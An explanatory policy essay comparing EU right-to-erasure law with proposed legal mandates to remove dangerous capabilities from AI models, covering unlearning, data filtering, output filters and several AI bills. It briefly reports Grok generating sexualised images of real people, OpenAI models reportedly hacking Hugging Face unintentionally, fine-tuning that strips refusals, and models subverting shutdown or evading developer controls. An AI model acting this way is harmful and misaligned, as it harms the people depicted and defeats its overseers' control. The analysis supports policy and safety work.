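# What the enforcement of erasure law suggests about requiring developers to remove dangerous capabilities from AI models

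## What erasure law requires, and what removing a capability would mean

Under European Union law, a person can require an organisation to delete data about them, or require a search engine to stop showing certain links in searches for their name. This right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, took its present form in a 2014 court ruling, and the EU later wrote it into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy statute. Organisations have handled such requests, and disputed some of them, ever since.

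A removal mandate would legally require an AI developer to take a dangerous capability out of a model. A dangerous capability is a model's ability to give substantial help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Erasure law also requires companies to remove something from their systems, and under either duty people can argue about what counts as removed. How far the experience with erasure law applies to a removal mandate depends on what each duty covers.

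### The Google Spain ruling

In January and March 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction to recover social security debts. The notices named Mario Costeja González. In March 2010, a Google search for his name still brought up both pages from the newspaper's online archive, and he complained to the Spanish data protection agency. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages, or at least shield them from search engines, and he wanted Google to stop linking to them. He argued that the proceedings had ended years before and that the notices were no longer relevant.

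The agency rejected the complaint against *La Vanguardia* because the newspaper had a legal justification for printing the notices. The Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs had ordered their publication to attract as many bidders as possible. The page therefore stayed online, but the agency upheld the complaint against Google. Google challenged that decision in Spain's National High Court, which asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the 1995 data protection directive, the GDPR's predecessor.

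On 13 May 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014) that a search engine processes personal data when it finds pages containing such data, indexes them, stores them temporarily and presents them in a particular order. The company that runs the search engine is therefore a controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used, and has duties separate from the publisher's. These include a duty to remove links from the results of a search for a person's name, even if the page stays online and was published lawfully.

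The Court rejected Greece and Austria's argument that a person in this position should go to the publisher, because other sites can easily copy a page and some publishers are beyond the reach of EU law. A publisher may also be able to rely on an exemption for journalism that a search engine apparently cannot. The judges added that the link may intrude on a person's privacy more than the page does, because a search on a name pulls scattered facts into a profile that hardly anyone could otherwise assemble.

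Google, the Polish government and the European Commission also objected that merely wishing to be forgotten should not be enough to have a link removed. The Court held that accurate and lawfully published information can become "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" as time passes, and that the person need not show that the link harms them. As a rule, their rights outweigh both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for their name. They may not if there is a particular reason, such as the person's role in public life. The Court saw no such reason in Costeja's case, sixteen years after the notices were published, but left the final finding to the Spanish court.

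### Article 17 of the GDPR

The European Union (2016) replaced the 1995 directive with the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 17 gives a person the right to have a controller erase data about them on any one of six grounds:

1. The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
2. The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground for using the data.
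3. The person objects to the use, and the controller has no overriding legitimate ground to continue. (Against direct marketing the objection is enough by itself.)
4. The controller has used the data unlawfully.
5. EU or national law obliges the controller to erase them.
6. An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

*The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, a plain-language guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists seven grounds for erasure because it counts objections to marketing separately. A controller may refuse erasure to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair, or for legal claims.

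The person sends the request to the controller, normally free of charge. The controller then judges, with no official involved at this stage, whether a ground for erasure applies and whether an exception defeats it. It has one month to report what it has done. It can take two more if the request is complex or it has many requests to deal with, provided it explains the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons within a month and tell the person that they can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

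The authority is the public body that enforces data protection law in a country or region. The person or the controller can challenge its binding decisions in court, and the person can also sue the authority if three months pass without news of the complaint. The person can also take the controller directly to court without going through the authority.

The one-month limit applies to the reply. Article 17 sets no fixed number of days for the erasure itself and requires only that it happen "without undue delay". The duty is also weaker once the controller has shared the data. If it has made the data public, it must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers about the request. It must also notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

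So the organisation that holds the data makes the first decision, and many organisations have had little practice at it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, published a survey of erasure in practice, *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). Thirty-two authorities took part and 764 controllers answered. Most of the controllers had received no erasure requests in two years. Seventeen authorities reported controllers whose internal procedure for such requests was missing, incomplete or seldom reviewed.

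### Delisting, deletion and anonymisation

The same erasure request can have very different results depending on who receives it. In an invented example, Ana Ferreira ran a café in a small Portuguese town until it went bankrupt in 2009. The local newspaper reported the bankruptcy, and a coffee wholesaler still has her customer file. She sends Google and the wholesaler the same message, asking them to remove what they have about her.

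If Google agrees, it delists the article. According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the company removes a page only from the results of searches that relate to the person's name. The story no longer appears in a search for "Ana Ferreira", but it still appears in a search for the name of the café, and the newspaper's own page is unchanged.

The wholesaler can delete Ana's row from its customer database, then look for the same details in old emails and marketing lists. Backups are harder because companies keep them to recover from accidents or attacks, and editing them can defeat that purpose. Her record may therefore survive in a backup until a newer one overwrites it. The EDPB survey found that many controllers left backups out of erasure without justifying it, and that some confused erasure with closing an online account while the data stayed in their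 internal systems.

Alternatively, the wholesaler can anonymise Ana's orders, which it would like to keep in its sales history for forecasting. Data protection law does not apply to anonymous data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, treat data as anonymous when they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The draft proposes three criteria: nobody should be able to isolate one individual's record, link it to other data or infer things about the individual from it. Data that meet all three count as safely anonymous, and data that fail any of them need a closer look.

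If the wholesaler replaces Ana's name with a code but keeps the list that matches codes to names, it can still identify her, so for the wholesaler the data remain personal. If it destroys the list but keeps the town, the dates and the quantities, a neighbour could still work out whose orders they were if the town had only one café. If it adds her purchases to a monthly total for the whole region, the result is very probably anonymous. The survey found controllers that had only used simple masking or replaced names with codes, and the Board does not accept either as a way of meeting an erasure request.

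Two features of the draft matter for a comparison with AI. First, anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they could find out through means reasonably likely to be used, so the same file can be anonymous for one company and personal for another. Second, the EDPB uses the word "anonymisation" even if the original is kept, and other rules govern whether it must be erased. A wholesaler that makes an anonymous copy but keeps Ana's file has therefore carried out anonymisation without erasing any data.

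### Why a model is not a database

The wholesaler could find Ana's record because a database keeps each customer in a row. A language model consists of weights instead of rows. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what the model does. To train the model, developers run text through it, have it predict each next word, measure how far off the prediction was, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text. After training, they could delete the text and the model would work just as before.

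A model's knowledge of any one subject is spread across numbers that also serve other subjects, and none of those numbers is labelled. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024), an introduction to the field by a Stanford computer scientist, gives the example of the statement that Joe Biden is the US president. It appeared in news articles, books and casual messages, and nobody could list every occurrence. It is also unclear where a subject ends, such as whether a model that has forgotten Biden should also forget the colour of his cat. Similarly, removing knowledge of nerve agents may or may not mean removing the chemistry of related pesticides. The policymakers of 2014 did not have trained models in mind. In Liu's account, erasure was easy to act on where a service stored its data in a structured way, as Google does with its index.

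A capability is even less like a database record than a fact is. A model might help someone make a weapon by combining ordinary biology with general skill at fixing failed experiments, even if no single document in its training data explains the whole process. A developer told to remove the capability therefore cannot simply look up where it is.

The developer can act in three places, one of which is the training data. In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous material from the text before training. This doesn't change an existing model, which the developer would have to retrain from scratch. Liu says people look for something better because retraining is expensive and because finding what to leave out of trillions of words can take a great deal of work.

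Developers can also try to remove a capability from a model's weights. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material, usually by briefly training it further on chosen examples. This costs far less than retraining the model from scratch. But developers often do not know how a model that had never seen the material would behave, so they have no clear target. Training after unlearning can also bring the material back, which is called relearning.

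The last is the output. Output suppression stops the model, or the system around it, from producing certain content, though the knowledge may remain in the weights. A developer might run a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or instruct the model to respond as though it lacked knowledge of a subject. Liu points out that a model needs good knowledge of a subject to imitate ignorance of it convincingly. A filter on the developer's servers offers no protection once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

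These methods roughly match the possible outcomes of Ana's request, though the parallel is an inference with no legal standing. Output suppression resembles delisting, since the material remains but one way to reach it is blocked. Data filtering is closest to deletion, but it works only on models that haven't been trained yet. Unlearning is more like anonymisation, which depends on whether someone with realistic means could recover what was removed.

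### The two duties compared

The column on removal mandates in the table below is inferred from how models work and what such a duty would have to achieve. It does not describe any particular statute.

| | Erasure and delisting | Removing a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The person the data concern; an authority or court if the controller refuses | A legislature or regulator, on behalf of the public |
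| How many requests | About 1.7 million to Google by February 2025; none in two years for most controllers in the EDPB survey | Few: a short list of capabilities, which developers would apply to each new model |
| What is targeted | Data about one identifiable person | An ability that draws on many sources and has no clear edge |
| Whether the information exists elsewhere | Often, and after delisting the original page stays up | Often, in textbooks, research papers and other models |
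| How much harm one failure does | Usually limited to one person or family | Possibly grave, and to many people |
| Who can check | Anyone can repeat a search; inside a company, only the controller or an authority with investigative powers | Specialists with access to the model and the knowledge to judge dangerous answers |

The duties are most alike in the fourth row. In both, the information usually survives somewhere else. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the duty to the search engine anyway, because a list of results makes access "appreciably easier". Someone could defend a removal mandate in the same way. The papers stay in the library, but a model that gathers them, explains them and answers follow-up questions makes the capability much easier to acquire. The strength of that argument depends on how hard the remaining steps are, which for a weapon depends on laboratories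 and materials as well as information.

Erasing personal data and removing a dangerous capability differ most in the harm they are meant to prevent. Erasure serves one person at a time, and the law allows a good deal of the information to remain available. The notices about Costeja stayed online, and controllers need only take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies. Partial removal still helps because a future employer or new neighbour is less likely to find the old story. Some erasure cases have much higher stakes, but the danger can still be limited to one family. In a request from Belgium that Google describes, the person said that links about historical events in South America put their own and their family's physical and psychological stability at risk. Google refused, citing the historical nature of the events and the person's involvement in them.

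Removing a weapon capability may leave less room for error than erasing personal data. Suppose, using invented figures, that an organisation receives 300 erasure requests and handles 99 per cent of them correctly. It fails about three people, each of whom can complain and have the mistake corrected. Now suppose an attacker makes 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model whose safeguard also works 99 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This overstates the danger, because real attempts are not independent and one answer is a long way from a working weapon. The difference remains, though, because the attacker can keep trying and no complaint procedure can undo a success.

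Another difference is that an erasure request comes with a name the controller can search for, while a removal mandate would start from a category such as "help with biological weapons". Someone would have to decide what that category covers before any developer could comply.

Verification is the only respect in which removing a capability might be easier than erasing personal data. Liu distinguishes unlearning that returns data to the people it came from, which may require proof, from unlearning that corrects a model's behaviour, where a good enough result may be enough. Proof is hard to get because two different sets of training data can in principle produce the same model, so an auditor who sees only the weights may be unable to tell whether a particular person's data was used. Testers can check for a capability through the model's behaviour, by asking it hazardous questions and grading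 the answers. But Liu accepts good enough results partly because the developer wants the correction and no law requires it. That would no longer be true under a removal mandate, and regulators would have to decide what test score counts as removal.

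## Laws and bills that would restrict what a model is able to do

None of the main AI laws in force in early December 2026 requires a developer to remove hazardous knowledge from a general-purpose model. Regulators have ordered companies to destroy whole models, but the reason was how the companies had obtained the training data, not what the models could do.

Legislators have enacted or proposed four kinds of duty, and one statute can contain several. A duty to remove requires filtering hazardous material out of the training data or changing the weights. A duty to suppress requires blocking certain outputs. A duty to withhold requires keeping the model off the market or shutting it down. A duty to report requires telling the public or an official what the model can do and how the developer has responded.

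### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The Act defines this broadly, as a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 requires providers, the companies that supply these models, to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level".

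Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not distinguish between unlearning and an output filter as ways to mitigate a risk, so a provider could rely on either. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, list unlearning among the tools a provider might use to comply with the article, but they find sizable gaps between what current techniques can do and what compliance would require.

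The Act has stronger wording for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, although those rules do not apply until December 2027. Article 9 requires the "elimination or reduction" of risks as far as technically feasible. But a company can eliminate a risk by changing how people use a system, without removing any knowledge from the model. Marino and colleagues also raise a question that the Act leaves open: if a company discovers that the training data for a high-risk system broke the Act's data rules and repairs the dataset, must it also remove the effect of the bad data from models it has already trained?

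The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it may request mitigation measures if its own evaluation of a model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It may also request that the provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Although these are called requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can talk to the provider first, and can make any commitments the provider offers binding.

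Restriction, withdrawal and recall all withhold a model. The power to request mitigation is less definite. Its wording does not rule out the Commission asking for retraining on filtered data or for unlearning, but this is an inference, as the Act does not mention either.

The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives filtering and cleaning training data as its first example of a mitigation. Its other examples include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving access to the model in stages. A provider that signs the Code must choose appropriate mitigations that withstand pressure such as attempts to retrain the model or trick it into answering, but it does not have to choose data filtering. The Code is voluntary, although it informs how the Commission judges companies that comply in some other way.

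Removing dangerous capabilities would matter most for biological risks. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate these risks, document them and describe them to the EU's AI Office. Methods, baselines and report formats differ, so officials have trouble comparing providers' results. Most evaluations cover the public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which can change the risk considerably. Officials also see little of how a provider responds internally to a worrying result.

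GovAI recommends that providers commit in advance to a specific response for each capability threshold, such as a model being able to guide a beginner through a dangerous procedure. That response could be removing the capability, though GovAI's summary does not propose this.

Erasure law also lets the organisation that receives a request decide first whether to comply, but the person who made the request can complain if it refuses. When an AI provider decides that an output filter is sufficient mitigation, no member of the public receives a refusal they can appeal.

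### Sexualised images of real people

Lawmakers have moved faster against one narrow capability, editing photographs of real people to undress them. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok generated the images, some of which showed children, and posted them publicly.

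Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had protected people in the UK from illegal content. On 16 January California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing and distributing the images. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before it deployed Grok's features in the EU. These authorities wanted the images to stop, and some wanted evidence that X had considered the risk beforehand, but they left the company to decide how to change the product.

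On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it said Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. It also announced a geoblock on generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, which blocks the function only for users who appear to be in places where such images are illegal. When Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards, it still produced sexualised pictures of people who the reporters had said did not consent.

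X therefore restricted only the model's outputs, and some of the restrictions depended on the user's location. This matched the demands. It also reflects the nature of the capability, since an image model that can reproduce a face and draw an unclothed body can combine the two, and each ability has lawful uses. A developer could leave nude images out of the training data, which would make the model somewhat less useful for medicine and art, but no regulator required xAI to do so.

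In May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to add a ban to the AI Act on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate depictions of an identifiable person without consent. Companies must comply by 2 December 2026. They may not market a system for that purpose, or market one without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. The second rule applies to general-purpose products such as Grok. It requires companies to suppress the images, so a company with an effective filter could comply even if the underlying model could still make them.

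Since 6 February 2026, creating such an image of an adult without consent has been a criminal offence in the UK. This punishes the user but does not restrict the model. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 also covers tools. One offence applies to anything made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, including an AI model, and ministers used the same legislation to ban nudification tools. A test of what a tool was made for works well against an app sold for undressing people, but less well against a general model that can do the same thing, which is the kind of model that would have a weapons capability.

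### China's numerical limits

China has gone furthest in regulating training data, and its rules include numerical criteria. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the standard sets out what the assessment should check.

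A developer samples each source of data before collecting from it, and should not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful. After collection, the developer samples the source again and drops it if it fails. Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items from the training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, at least 98 per cent must be acceptable.

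The finished model must also pass two tests. The developer keeps a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from it. A second bank holds questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. The second test matters because a model that refused everything would pass the first.

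The data rules are a form of removal, but they tolerate many failures. A hand-checked sample of 4,000 items could contain 160 unacceptable ones and still pass, and a model could pass after answering 15 of 300 forbidden questions. The tests mostly cover political and social content, such as subversion of the state, extremism and discrimination, where a reduction is useful even if some content remains. The same percentages would offer much weaker protection against instructions that could cause harm by reaching just one capable person.

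Under China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model. Few other laws in force require developers to act on the model itself. However, the aim is to prevent the content from appearing again, and the regulation sets no test of whether the model retains the knowledge behind it.

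### State law and the bills in Congress

American AI laws in force mostly concern reporting. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's approach as trusting frontier companies, which build the most advanced models, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. No federal statute requires developers even to evaluate a model's risks before release, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), a proposed law that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published on 4 December.

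The clearest wording on removal in Congress is in a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders introduced it on 3 September 2026, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new federal agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and "supervise the removal" of them. The first is closer to a disposition than to knowledge, and a developer might try to train it away. The second draws on the same skills that security teams use to defend networks. The summary does not explain how a developer would remove either, or how the agency would know that the removal had worked.

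The bill would ban superintelligence outright, and its definition includes a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant abilities. A system would therefore still meet the definition if its developer had suppressed an ability that a little further training would restore. The summary does not require the removal of dangerous capabilities to be similarly hard to reverse.

An earlier proposal would have restricted the training data instead. In its recommendations to the US Senate, the Future of Life Institute (2024) called for a ban on training models on "the most dangerous dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. This duty to remove data would be comparatively clear, because a regulator could list the papers or types of experiment to exclude. However, a model might still infer some of the same information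 from the research that remained. The Institute's December 2026 text instead proposes independent testing before a system is used or deployed, and a ban on the most dangerous systems.

Most of the other federal proposals would have officials judge the model as a whole. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led in July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers of such models would have to produce transparency and incident reports. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual outside audit. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls the act "a visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power attached.

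Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two that appeared in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, with independent organisations doing the testing.

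The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use, and models would have to meet government safety standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". That authority would begin almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

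The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies limit how quickly capabilities grow. Such a limit does not fit neatly into any of the four classes, because it would prevent or delay a capability before anyone had to remove it and would apply to the general pace of progress more than to any one kind of knowledge.

Two narrower House bills came out in the summer. One, introduced on 25 June, would only require developers to report dangerous activity, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The other followed an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues responded on 23 July with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown,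 according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The power would apply to systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* (2026). This test is based on what a model can do, even if it has not yet caused such harm.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, circulated a draft bill with a much higher bar. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge could halt a model only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the original Politico story, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress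 a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

A model might be able to give serious help with a biological weapon for months before anyone tried to use it that way, so the ability alone probably would not meet the "imminent" standard in Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

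The table gives the central duty in each federal proposal. Some of the wording comes from summaries or press reports and may differ from the statutory language.

| Proposal | Central duty or power | Source of the wording | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| House reporting bill (June 2026) | "report the models' dangerous capabilities" | PYMNTS | Report |
| Shutdown bill (July 2026) | "order a company to shut down AI model" | Roll Call | Withhold |
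| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | "transparency requirements, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency authority" | *Congress moves at tech pace* | Report, withhold |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | "power to block dangerous models" | Hashim and colleagues | Report, withhold |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | "Supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities" | Sanders and Casar | Remove, withhold |
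| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Use or release "prohibited only if there is an imminent threat" | The News International | Withhold, report |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | "approval required before one can be released" | Hashim and colleagues | Withhold |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) | "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" | Hashim and colleagues | Withhold, report |
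| AI Threat Prevention Act (December 2026) | "independent safety testing before these systems are used or deployed" | Future of Life Institute | Withhold |

A power to withhold approval could still lead to removal in practice. If the Commerce Department refused to approve a model because it gave too much help with pathogens, the developer might retrain it on filtered data, attempt unlearning or put a stricter filter on its answers before trying again. The stricter answer filter would usually be the cheapest option. The department would then have to decide whether a filter was enough, a question that a removal mandate would settle in advance.

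## Four views on what developers should be required to do

People who work on these questions disagree about whether a filter is enough. Some researchers want developers to remove hazardous knowledge from the model itself. A large group of computer scientists and lawyers would accept blocked outputs and reasonable efforts, because they doubt that anyone can do more. Sponsors of powers to approve models or shut them down would act on the whole model. Many companies that build or use open-weight models oppose restrictions on them. Few of them have addressed a removal mandate directly, so how these groups would respond to one is partly an inference.

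### Take the knowledge out of the model

Filters no longer protect a model once its developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Anyone with a copy can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) treat this as the central difficulty of open-weight safety. Attackers could consistently undo protections added after training with at most several hundred steps of further training.

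O'Brien and colleagues propose leaving hazardous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has little to recover. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, argues in a shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*, that even a model tricked out of all its refusals "is unlikely to be helpful if it is entirely ignorant of dangerous knowledge". In the researchers' tests, their models trained on filtered data resisted retraining far longer than those they had protected only after training.

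EleutherAI does not promise that filtering is permanent, since an attacker with enough good data could teach the model what the filter left out. It hopes only that the model will be resistant enough to stop people who lack such data. As a rough guide to the cost, O'Brien and colleagues cite more than $200,000 for a research dataset of fairly harmless biology papers and its accompanying test questions. They expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. A government could easily pay such sums, so filtering mainly protects against poorer attackers.

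O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which a model picks up from a small share of its training documents. They think it works less well against tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which do not depend on precise facts. If they are right, a removal mandate could sensibly cover specialist knowledge of pathogens but would be a poor fit for the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the Sanders and Casar bill also lists for removal.

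*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that confines each category of hazardous knowledge to its own module, which the developer can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research with the company AE Studio, describes the results as preliminary. It has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will. AE Studio has nevertheless promoted a policy based on the method, in which an American developer would remove the dangerous capabilities from a leading model to make open release acceptable, then publish the weights.

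### Marino and colleagues on unlearning as compliance

Filtering has to happen before training. For models that already exist, Marino and colleagues look to unlearning. They begin with erasure law, noting that the right to be forgotten has motivated unlearning research from the start and that other scholars doubt unlearning can ever satisfy it. They then set erasure law aside and look for new uses of unlearning under the EU's AI Act.

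Their definition of unlearning covers only methods that change the model's parameters, so an output filter does not count. The formal version compares two models. One is the model the developer would get by retraining from scratch without the unwanted data. The other is the model that the unlearning method produces from the existing one. Because training involves chance, each procedure can produce many different models, and the test is whether the two sets of possible results are nearly indistinguishable. For any group B of possible models, it requires that

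P(retrained model is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in B) + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. The numbers ε and δ set how much difference the test allows. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact, and the result is statistically the same as if the model had never seen the data.

The definition starts from a list of data to forget, but a broad category of dangerous help doesn't come with such a list. Marino and colleagues call this one of the open problems in forgetting a concept. They also accept that a model might assemble dangerous answers from what remains.

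They find six uses for unlearning under the Act:

- improving accuracy by removing mislabelled or outdated data
- reducing bias
- protecting confidential training data from people who try to extract it
- undoing the effects of data that an attacker planted in the training set
- curbing other risky outputs, including knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- preventing outputs that infringe copyright

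The test for successful unlearning depends on its purpose. A developer who wants better accuracy can measure accuracy, without proving that every bad record is gone. For weapons knowledge, the developer should test the specific behaviour it wants to change. In copyright, unlearning may prevent later infringing outputs but probably does not cure the breach committed by training on a work whose owner had opted out. A removal mandate would likewise have to specify whether the offence lies in using the data, having the capability or producing the answer.

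Marino and colleagues ask lawmakers to endorse unlearning explicitly as a way to comply, which would permit developers to use it but not require them to. O'Brien and colleagues present filtering training data as one safeguard among several. Their work can be extended to argue for making either method compulsory, because if only missing knowledge protects a model that has left the developer's control, a law that accepts an output filter does nothing for open-weight models.

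### Suppress the outputs and make reasonable efforts

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) makes the fullest argument against expecting that much from removal. Its more than thirty contributors include legal scholars, computer scientists, and staff of Google and Microsoft, which a mandate would affect. Liu, whose introduction to unlearning makes some of the same points, is also a contributor.

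They draw on erasure law throughout. Researchers began working on unlearning partly because they read Article 17 as applying to trained models as well as to databases, a reading that Bogen and colleagues call unsettled. Bogen and colleagues think it would be extreme to interpret the law as requiring a developer to destroy a model trained on thousands of people's data because one of them asked for erasure. Researchers hoped unlearning would be a more selective alternative.

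With generative AI, "unlearning" came to cover two aims, which they call removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data. The reliable way to do this is to delete the data and train a new model. Some methods reduce how much retraining this takes, but they have to be in place before the first training run, so a developer cannot add them to an existing model. Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely, either by adjusting the trained model or by putting filters around it. By these definitions, much of what other researchers call unlearning is suppression, including brief further training to steer a model away from a subject.

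Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do:

1. **Suppression does not replace removal.** The information may remain in the model and may surface later. If a statute demands the removal of specific training data, a filter probably does not satisfy it.
2. **Removal does not guarantee suppression.** CommonCanvas, an image generator, learned only from pictures with Creative Commons licences. Some were personal photographs that included Mickey Mouse, and the model can still draw something that resembles him.
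3. **A model is not the same as its outputs.** A user's prompt also contributes information. A model retrained without one patient's records might still reveal something about that patient's health, by combining what it learned from similar people with details the user typed in.
4. **An output is not the same as its use.** Someone can put a harmless answer to a harmful purpose, and no change to the model controls what happens next.
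5. **Unlearning has side effects.** Removing or suppressing one thing usually affects others, and developers cannot always predict which.

The second mismatch matters most for weapons. Bogen and colleagues accept that a developer may be able to remove some intrinsically dangerous data, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But they point out that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. Removing all of high-school chemistry would probably be far too broad.

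This does not fully answer the argument for filtering. Bogen and colleagues note that having a formula is far from having a weapon, and O'Brien and colleagues aimed to filter specialist biology and laboratory techniques, not the basics. The two groups disagree more about where the dangerous part of a capability comes from than about chemistry lessons. A filter can catch much of it if it comes mostly from a few thousand specialist papers, but no acceptable filter can if a strong enough model can work it out from textbooks. Models are more likely to be able to do this as they become more capable, which is a reason to doubt that results on small models will carry over.

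The third and fourth mismatches matter even if removal works perfectly. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks a model to explain one difficult step. The explanation might be ordinary chemistry, but it could be the information the user was missing. They also consider a model that proposes new drugs. Such a model is arguably meant to lower the expertise needed for drug discovery, and often only experiments and trials can show whether a molecule it suggests is safe.

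They therefore warn policymakers not to believe that unlearning can produce models that do "everything but X". The computer scientist Ed Felten identified the same mistake in proposals for computers that could run any program except the forbidden ones. They note that a toaster cannot design a bioweapon but can do little besides make toast.

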